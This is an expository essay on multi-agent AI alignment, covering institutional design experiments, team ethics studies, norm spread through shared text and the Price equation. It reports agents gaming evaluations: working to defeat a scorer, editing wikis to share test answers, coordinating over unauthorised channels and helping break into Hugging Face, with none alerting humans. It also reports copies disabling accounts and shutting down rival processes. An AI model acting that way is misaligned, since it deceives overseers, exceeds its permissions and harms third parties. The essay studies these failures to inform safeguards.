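Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. The companies fail their own shareholders, who can't benefit from the profits if they die. An aligned chief executive would warn the board that events were heading toward a catastrophe for every company's owners, and would seek human help to prevent it. He argued that competition explains why firms invest so much, but doesn't explain why people never receive the proceeds.

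Christiano also doubted that caring for humans would be a serious handicap. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99 per cent of their income and one person reinvested 95 per cent, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is about a third.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A company's board might at first hold regular meetings to correct its automated chief executive, then drop them because competitors without such meetings move faster. The system might warn the board that decisions will get worse without the meetings, and the board might tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board would prefer every company to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Christiano considered it a central case of misalignment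 when a system keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want.

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. The rest is about how much speed a company loses by keeping its agents answerable, which neither side had measurements of, and whether principals who foresee a bad outcome can bind themselves to avoid it.

On the second point, the public goods game partly supports Critch. Even if four honest agents all warn their principals that universal free-riding will leave everyone with 1, each principal still gains 0.5 by withholding. The warning gives the principals a reason to want a binding agreement, but it doesn't create one. Christiano's position is more convincing where a few powerful parties can negotiate and watch each other. Another participant in the debate pointed out that the leading states already regulate companies for reasons much less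 serious than extinction, and have so far avoided nuclear war. Thousands of firms that can't observe one another's agents would find it harder to coordinate.

### Institutions as the remedy

An institution here means a set of rules that a group can enforce. In the public goods game, a fine of slightly more than 0.5 for withholding would make contributing the selfish choice in a group of 4, and a fine of 0.97 would do so in a group of 64. The agents would not have to change, and if the fine led them all to contribute, none would pay it.

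In practice someone must detect the offence, decide on the penalty and correct mistakes. Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that researchers should therefore evaluate a model together with the institution it operates in. They focus on sanctions, and ask for arrangements that make a sanction understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, not for more punishment. They propose tests that vary the model, the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement method and how a group can recover after a breach. They present this as an agenda and say that they do not yet have all the answers.

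**Quotas and laws.** The most detailed experiment so far is Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which extended the GovSim fishery so that five agents could propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law, the agents voted, and laws that passed took effect automatically in every later round. An agent that could not obtain seven units of fish in a round, from its catch or its savings, dropped out permanently. Rehm ran the experiment five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

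| Fish supply and rules | Runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation |
|---|---|
| Ample, no laws | 52.5% |
| Ample, laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Scarce, no laws | 0% |
| Scarce, laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Scarce, one agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% |
| Scarce, majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Scarce, majority vote, treasury of 100 units | 27.5% |

The improvement with ample fish is promising but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. One model, Mistral Small 4, did worse with laws than without them.

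Under scarcity, the lake could eventually yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. The group could save itself by expelling a member early. Laws to expel a named agent made up 17 per cent of proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposed limits on catches.

Rehm then put the same expulsion law to voters in different forms. It won approval 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Letting voters read the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them then described the expulsion in their own words.

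More informative ballots therefore made the group less likely to pass a law that could have saved it. But a designer who wanted only to maximise survival would then have a reason to conceal the victim's name, so survival is too narrow a test of an institution. Eleven groups survived with each of the two most successful additions in the table. With extended reasoning, all 11 survived by removing members, while with a treasury, 10 of the 11 kept all five members. A treasury of 100 units can feed one agent for 14 rounds, so no one had to be removed, but the agents still had to pass a law to distribute it.

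**Monitoring and reputation.** In GovSim, agents keep their names and see each other's catches, so they can confront any agent that takes too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so none could build a reputation. Real deployments may resemble the second case. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, so a bad reputation does it little harm. Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organisations responsible and keeping records of what their agents did. This would also make milder penalties, such as refusing to trade with an offender, more effective.

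Monitoring can help fishers protect a shared stock by revealing large catches, but it can also help sellers collude by revealing price cuts. A seller who expects its rival to notice a price cut has less reason to make one. For markets where sellers choose how much to produce, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) addresses collusion by adding a public rulebook that no agent can alter. This approach designs rules to govern the sellers instead of trying to improve each seller's preferences.

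Agents may also coordinate in ways their rules forbid. Törnberg recounts an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system evaluating them.

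A group can recover from a breach only if some of the resource remains. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed fisheries, the weaker agents usually agreed to restraint at the first discussion, but that discussion came after the first harvest. If three of the five agents had overfished by then, the fish stock had already collapsed. A quota that applied from the first month would have protected these groups better than persuasion or punishment afterwards.

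Törnberg proposes several further rules for populations of AI research agents and suggests how each might backfire. Operators could earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other papers. This would discourage free-riding, but agents might write superficial reviews to collect credits, or trade favourable ones. Promoting the reviewers with the best records might reward conformity and concentrate power. Törnberg has built a journal that applies such rules, and proposes giving matched populations of the same agents different rules to compare the results. Such experiments can measure whether agents keep to the aims people set for them, but not whether those aims are legitimate. For example, two shops' agents could obey every rule their owners had agreed on while customers kept paying 10.

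## Teams in which each agent does only its part

Agents that share a goal can still fail to achieve it when they divide the work. Each may do its own part correctly while none checks that the combined result meets the goal. This can happen even if all the agents serve the same principal and none defers to a majority.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

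| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if the court decides each question by a separate majority vote, it finds that the defendant broke a valid contract but is not liable. The court must either overrule a majority or contradict itself, which List and Pettit call a discursive dilemma.

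The court could vote only on the first two questions and derive the verdict from them. This removes the contradiction, but it can commit a group to something that no member supports. In another example, three workers will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker thinks a different condition is not met, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so a group that votes on the conditions one by one will buy the device. Similarly, a team that gives each sub-question to a different agent may combine the answers into a plan that every member would have rejected.

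List and Pettit prove that no voting rule avoids the problem in every case if it gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike. A group can avoid the problem by leaving some questions open. If it votes on k questions and adopts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, it never contradicts itself. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject any one adopted answer, so at least one member must accept them all, and that member's views are consistent. The court has three questions, so it would need the support of more than two-thirds of its judges, which means all three, and it would decide nothing because they don't all agree on any question.

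### A consultancy and a software team

Few teams of AI agents vote on every question, so experiments are needed to show what happens when agents divide the work. Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents running on the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1, on twelve tasks in which the profitable choice conflicted with good conduct.

Ten tasks asked for a consultant's proposal. Each drew on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Team members with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to simulate the discussion itself.

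Seven language models from different companies graded the proposals. They judged business value on six criteria, including originality, savings and speed, and ethics on eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution, including privacy and freedom from discrimination.

The researchers needed no graders for the two software tasks because they could run the finished programs. One program recommended 50 news articles. Its business score depended on total views and its ethics score on the share of misinformation, which the researchers had made more popular than accurate news. The other program selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers scored it on average cost and missed cases, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

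The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who often refinanced their loans, many of them poor or from minorities. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed financial health programmes instead, scoring 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team planned to find such customers by postcode and send them automated refinancing offers, scoring 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Some team members raised ethical concerns, but these led only to a recommendation to prepare documents for regulators.

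Refusals, which received top marks for ethics, explain only part of the gap. Excluding them reduced the consultancy gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters also scored teams lower. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 proposals, without telling them which came from teams, and to judge what would happen if the client carried them out. The human ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders. However, only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethics expert.

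The business scores are harder to interpret. The grading instructions penalised proposals that switched to a "more generic or ethical problem", so an agent that offered the bank an ethical alternative lost business points. Teams may also have scored higher because they did more work. Single agents had extra iterations in the software tasks, but Shen and colleagues report no comparison with equal computing budgets.

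The transcripts suggest how the teams came to neglect ethics. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did their work without considering those concerns. Some of the agents with narrow tasks ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. Agents that refused to take part also stopped receiving emails, so their refusal only removed them from the team, whereas an agent working alone would have ended the work by refusing.

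In one run of the news task, the team's documentation promised to minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking formula:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The team's formula put the most suspect articles first, and 88 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation. The single agent's formula lowered an article's score as its risk of misinformation rose, and 20 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation. The team's formula would suit a queue of articles awaiting fact-checking, so the coder may have misunderstood what it was for. If so, the low ethics score reflects poor coordination more than a willingness to spread falsehoods.

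### What a better model changed

With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. Most of the improvement was in teams. Single agents' ethics scores on these tasks barely changed, so the newer model had not simply become more cautious everywhere.

This result is evidence against the claim that training individual agents can't help a team, but the experiment did not isolate training as the cause of the improvement. Although Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 specifically for safety when acting as an agent, the two models differ in many ways.

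The case against relying on single-agent tests is stronger. When the two models worked alone on the consultancy tasks, their ethics scores differed by 0.07, which was not statistically significant. In teams, the difference was 0.50. Testing agents only individually would therefore have missed most of the improvement, as it had missed most of the original problem.

The improvement was also uneven. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by 0.21, so the gap between them did not change. In two consultancy tasks, about a car plant and an election, Opus 4.5 teams still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) concludes that a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

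The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that hierarchy and connections had little effect, although ethics scores fell as more agents were instructed to ignore ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 teams scored lower on ethics than single Sonnet 4 agents, a gap similar to that for Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 showed no such gap because its single agents also scored poorly on ethics.

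### Agents too alike to divide the work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the company's Frontier Red Team, describes larger groups. Between 10 and 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared body of code. The researchers recorded what share of the proposed changes the group merged into the main version, and how much each agent worked on files that others had also written. If an agent wrote a share s of a file, its code-sharing score is

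Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s,

summed over its files. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0, and one that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.18.

When groups of 80 agents built a game, those running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because they kept to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial sharing of files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and the game was bad whichever model the agents ran. A high merge rate may therefore mean only that the agents avoided conflicting changes.

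Agents also struggled to divide the work because they made the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". When each agent in another group had to build its own impressive project, more than half chose either an image-rendering program or a compiler that could compile itself. They could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

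Teams did better when the parts of a task were independent. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. Within the directories that the separate agents had to search, the two methods performed about equally well per token. The group's threefold advantage per token overall is misleading because about half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would uncover more than either alone.

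Following instructions too narrowly could also turn agents against one another. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different language, but didn't tell them about one another. The copies mistook one another for saboteurs, disabled accounts and wrote software to shut down rival processes. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were left unresolved, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

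### When the deciding facts are divided

A group can also reach the wrong answer when each member holds only some of the facts. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of Ann, and each knows a different point in favour of Bea. Together they know four points for Bea and two for Ann, but each agent alone knows more in favour of Ann. Unless they share their points for Bea and give them weight, they will agree on Ann.

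Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions like this, 400 times per model. Most models' groups chose the better option in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, while Mythos 5 groups did so in about 85 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This sets an upper limit for the groups but isn't a fair comparison, because the single agent didn't have to find the facts through discussion. The groups' low scores show how readily agents treated agreement as evidence, even when they were relying on the same few facts.

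Trusting lone voices more would make agents easier to deceive. In another test, an agent relied on four informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so better models may at least learn when to trust a lone voice.

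### What gets lost between agents

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 15 ways that small groups of agents can fail. The table gives the rates for six of them.

| Situation | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A travel or trading team receives an ambiguous request | No agent asks the user what it means | Every run |
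| A medical team includes a biased senior doctor | The final plan repeats the doctor's error | 10 of 10 runs if the instructions stress the doctor's experience, 0 of 10 if not |
| Seven of ten agents rely on popular sources carrying a false story | The summary accepts the story | 6 of 10 runs |
| One agent reports map values to another | A reported value is false | 72 of 128 reports |
| Three agents write a market report | They duplicate work | 18 of 18 runs |
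| Two of three necessary tasks are poorly rewarded | A task remains undone | 3 of 3 runs |

Other failures were rarer. Sellers kept prices high in 4 of 15 runs, and agents failed in all ten attempts to get a secret number past a monitor to another agent. These rates come from very few runs, some with older models such as GPT-4o, in settings designed to provoke failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often deployed teams fail.

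The effect of dividing the work is clearest when requests are ambiguous. GPT-4o always asked for clarification when working alone and never when working in a team. In the trading team, the agent that interpreted the request could send messages only to the agents that placed the orders, so the team's design discouraged questions.

Details also disappeared as work passed along a chain. One agent interpreted a technical report, a second drafted an advertisement from the interpretation, and a third polished the draft. GPT-5 compared the result with the report and gave average distortion scores between 5.7 and 7.3, where 10 means fabrication. More than half of the 61 distortions were omissions. The experiment did not test a single agent doing the whole task, and it might exaggerate too when writing an advertisement.

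Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* compares a team of five agents with a single agent in a simulated company handling a service outage. Each agent on the team recorded the part of the events relevant to its job, and the billing record ended up wrong. The team did not correct it even after all five agents had seen the decisive evidence. A single agent given the same events did not make this error. The author found the effect only after trying several scenarios in which the team kept accurate records, so it may be uncommon.

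Showing every agent the whole task, which seems an obvious remedy, can lead agents to duplicate each other's work. In the market-report experiment, Huang and colleagues found more duplication when the three writers could see the user's original request as well as their own assignments.

Another remedy is to make one agent responsible for the team's overall result. Huang and colleagues tried this with three agents that had to plan a festival despite conflicting cultural demands. When a fourth agent only summarised their positions, one of three runs reached the required level of agreement, and only intermittently. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs reached that level within a few rounds. But the fourth agent also scored the agreement, so it was grading the success of its own proposals.

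## How norms spread through text that agents share

When agents divide a task, they pass each other text, and any text that stays in place can also influence agents that start later. An agent might leave a note in a file, on a web page or in a shared memory before its run ends. When another agent reads the note, it becomes part of that agent's context, the text that a language model takes into account when it answers. The second agent may adopt the note's method or aim and leave a note of its own. Researchers who study human societies call this cultural transmission. A habit can spread this way without anyone retraining the model, and it can last as long as the text does, even if each agent runs for only an hour.

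### Copying on a wiki

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made thousands of edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer timed questions about public statistics, and some discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside the test environment. They posted questions and answers there so that other agents with the same task could prepare, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters revealed it.

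The agents remembered nothing after their runs, so one group could pass information to the next only through the wiki's pages. A typical username was active for two hours, while a typical page stayed up for about fifteen days before the wiki's moderator deleted it.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the 1,201 usernames under which agents had written on pages about the test questions. They reconstructed what each newcomer could have seen on the page it edited and in the list of recent edits. When agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their messages, they picked each option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. For example, if 20% of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put it in theirs.

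Choosing pages from a list of recent edits was enough to concentrate the agents on a few pages, because each edit moved a page back to the top of the list, where more agents would see it. In a simulation where newcomers either created a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits, 8.4 per cent of pages attracted at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7 per cent on the real wiki.

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 pairs of alternatives and fitted the formula

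P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

Here ρ is form A's share of the uses already on the page, and P is the probability that a newcomer uses A. The "floors" μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent uses A or B when it has seen only the other form.

This response is a straight line with a slope below 1, unlike the steep S-shaped response that trapped some populations in the opinion experiments. The wiki agents reproduced a majority without exaggerating it, so a form's early lead should gradually disappear. If each group of agents reads only what the previous group wrote, the gap between a form's current share and its long-run share, μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), is multiplied by 1 − μ_A − μ_B from one group to the next.

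| Kind of wording | Example | Average sum of the floors | Early lead left after five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 0.09 | 62% |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.23 | 27% |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.28 | 19% |

Coined names keep an early lead longest because an agent that hasn't seen one is unlikely to produce it. On the real wiki, leads probably lasted longer than the table shows, since agents could also read text from much earlier groups. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes on a page first can steer later agents without access to the models or their instructions.

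The evidence for copying is strong but indirect. No log records which pages the agents read, and agents using the same page often had similar tasks, so they could have chosen similar words without copying. Similar tasks don't explain the coined names as well. The analysis covers only names, wording and the choice of page. Goals or false answers might not spread as easily.

Language-model agents can copy indiscriminately in laboratory experiments. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that they copied more often than any other group, including people, but that an agent's copying was only weakly correlated with its earnings (r = 0.25). The correlation was 0.87 to 0.90 for two search algorithms in the same experiment.

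Agents have probably left messages for each other in other places too. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it is unconfirmed. The behaviour also extends beyond OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

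### Influence and imitation on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has produced far more text than the wikis but weaker evidence that agents influence one another. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to early October. The number of agents active each week fell by more than 90 per cent from about 124,000 at launch.

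Much of the activity on Moltbook followed patterns familiar from human sites. A few posts attracted most of the discussion, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. The clearest difference was in voting. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook they grew as that number to the power of 0.79, so a discussion ten times as large received only about six times as many upvotes. Only 0.31 per cent of votes were downvotes. Even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically only three comments deep.

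De Marzo and colleagues attribute the patterns to agents following majorities and favouring popular content, but their measurements don't test this. If a site shows every agent the same popular posts, those posts will collect most of the comments even if reading them doesn't change any agent's later behaviour. The agents also ran on the same software framework, OpenClaw, and similar models given similar instructions may write similar posts without reading each other's. To detect influence, researchers would have to compare an agent's behaviour before and after it read a post, or randomly vary what agents see. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) directly examines influence on Moltbook.

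Human involvement makes influence even harder to measure. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. People wrote the agents' initial instructions, and the site had no way to verify that an agent had written a post by itself. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. That is probably right, but a few posts written by people could still have set topics that thousands of agents took up. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from behaviour that arises among the agents.

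Spam also distorts the data. The researchers excluded 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These were under 1 per cent of posts but held about half of all the comments collected.

### The message board at OpenAI

In the July 2026 incident that Törnberg recounts, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined the intrusion into Hugging Face. The record of this incident includes the agents' reasoning as they read each other's messages, which the records from the wikis and Moltbook lack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events in the intrusion, but a log of events can't show why the agents took part.

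METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) goes much further. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading and could not always catch the agents' mistakes.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they could exploit specified flaws in software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked others for help through a shared system. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

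Agents soon began passing goals to one another through the board. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer took over and later directed work by hundreds of agents. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received assignments that traced back to the newcomer.

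A mistaken belief also spread among the agents, who had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers. OpenAI ran no such check, but the board's largest projects became mainly attempts to defeat it.

METR traced the spread of one convention, the "mailbox", which is a folder for messages to a particular agent. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the board had become cluttered. The next day, an agent looked at someone else's mailbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention, and made one for itself. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes. They also introduced signatures to prevent impersonation, and a later group that rediscovered the board adopted the signatures from them.

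Other norms concerned what agents owed each other. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others useful information. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. METR noticed no free-riding, unlike in the public goods experiments, where reasoning models did free-ride. But these agents were cooperating against the wishes of their principal, OpenAI.

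### Joining and refusing

At first, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board took part in the attack. Participation rose above 90 per cent after one of them reported a breakthrough on 11 July. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined.

METR had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

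| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The table suggests that such appeals to peers were less common than the hope of learning something useful. But agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and the board may have encouraged that hope.

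METR describes only one agent that refused outright, after concluding that the activity was malicious. Another limited what it was willing to do but kept taking part. The roughly 500 agents that did not join can't be counted as having refused, because most were probably no longer using the board when the attack took off.

Agents also spread restraint through the board. When one agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. At other times, agents followed the board's rules in place of outside ones. One agent found some credentials and treated the absence of a "hold" on the board as permission to try them. In all the transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

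### Whether the board changed the agents' conduct

The incident shows norms spreading through a large population, but it doesn't show that well-behaved agents became worse by reading the board. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's technical report supports this with data on the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model had solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

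Training had also prepared the agents for this behaviour. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the activity had sometimes been rewarded in its training for cheating and for probing its surroundings. The model had also learned, in rare cases, to communicate through improvised channels, and further training reinforced the habit. When OpenAI replaced the shared system on 6 July, it erased an earlier message board. Two days later, agents had started two new ones, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. The habit of setting up boards must have survived in the model, whereas the mailboxes and signatures spread through text. Deleting a board removes its text but may not stop later agents from building another.

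There was also no comparison group. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and nobody gave the same agents the same impossible tasks without a board. Participation may have jumped on 11 July because agents followed their peers' example, or because they learned that the attack was working, in which case the same news from a human might have had the same effect. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some agents only the technical news and others the same news plus messages from agents that had joined or refused.

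When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that safeguards on each agent could have prevented much of the behaviour before it spread, though the test didn't measure the board's influence.

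## The Price equation: measuring selection within and between groups

Shared text can change agents' behavior without changing their models. A population can also change because people copy some agents more often than others. Suppose a company runs several teams of agents and expands the teams that perform best. Agents that help their teammates to their own disadvantage may become less common within every team, yet more common overall if teams with many helpers grow fast enough. The Price equation measures selection within teams and selection between teams separately.

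George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published the equation in 1970 and extended it to populations divided into groups in 1972. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who had helped get the first paper published, applied the equation to social behaviour in 1975. Prosocial World (2022) quotes Hamilton recalling that Price's formula gave him a far better understanding of group selection.

Price worked on genes, but *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) stresses that the equation holds for any two collections whose members can be matched as parents and offspring. For AI agents, a parent is an agent that someone copies, and its offspring are the copies.

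### Deriving the equation

Take a population of n agents and follow it through one round of copying. The derivation needs four quantities for each agent i:

- zᵢ is the agent's trait, expressed as a number. For example, it could be 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it doesn't.
- wᵢ is the agent's fitness, the number of agents in the next round that descend from it. An agent that simply stays in use counts as one descendant of itself.
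- zᵢ′ is the average trait of those descendants.
- Δzᵢ is zᵢ′ − zᵢ, the change that occurs in copying.

A bar over a letter marks the average over all n agents, so w̄ is average fitness and z̄ is the average trait. The next round contains nw̄ agents, and their average trait is

z̄′ = Σ wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) / (nw̄).

Multiplying both sides by w̄ and then subtracting w̄z̄ gives

w̄(z̄′ − z̄) = [(1/n) Σ wᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄] + (1/n) Σ wᵢΔzᵢ.

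The expression in square brackets is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Writing Δz̄ for the change in the average trait and E for an average over agents, we get the Price equation:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The selection term, Cov(w, z), measures change that arises because some agents leave more copies than others. The transmission term, E(wΔz), measures change that arises because copies differ from their originals, so it is zero if copying is perfect.

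Now suppose the agents belong to groups of equal size. Each agent's fitness is its group's average, W, plus the agent's own deviation from that average. Its trait is likewise the group's average, Z, plus a deviation. When we multiply fitness by trait and average over the population, the products of a group average and an individual deviation cancel out, because the deviations in each group add up to zero. What remains is

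Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_g(w, z)].

Cov(W, Z) is the covariance between the groups' averages and measures selection between groups. Cov_g(w, z) is the covariance among the members of group g, and its average over all groups measures selection within groups. If the groups differ in size, larger groups get proportionally more weight.

### Two teams of ten

Imagine 20 agents in two teams of ten. Half of the agents are cooperators, with z = 1, and the others have z = 0. If x is the share of cooperators in an agent's team, its fitness is

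w = 1 + 2x − 0.5z.

Each cooperator adds 0.2 to the fitness of everyone in its team, including itself, but gives up 0.5 of its own. Cooperating therefore lowers its fitness by a net 0.3 and raises the team's total by a net 1.5. This is a social dilemma like the public goods game, except that the payoff is copies instead of money. Copying is perfect, and fractions of a copy are averages.

Suppose one team has 8 cooperators and the other has 2. Average fitness is 2.2 in the more cooperative team and 1.3 in the other, each 0.45 away from the overall average of 1.75. The teams' shares of cooperators are each 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, so the between-group term is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. Inside each team, cooperators have 0.5 less fitness than non-cooperators. The variance of z in each team is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group term is −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08.

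The two terms add up to 0.055. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.75 gives 0.031, so the share of cooperators in the whole population rises from 50 to 53.1 per cent. Yet the share falls within each team, from 80 to 76.4 per cent in one and from 20 to 13.8 per cent in the other.

The table compares this result with two variations.

| Situation | Cooperators in each team | Fitness | Between groups | Within groups | Share of cooperators afterwards |
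|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators mostly together | 8 and 2 | 1 + 2x − 0.5z | +0.135 | −0.08 | 53.1% |
| Cooperators evenly spread | 5 and 5 | 1 + 2x − 0.5z | 0 | −0.125 | 42.9% |
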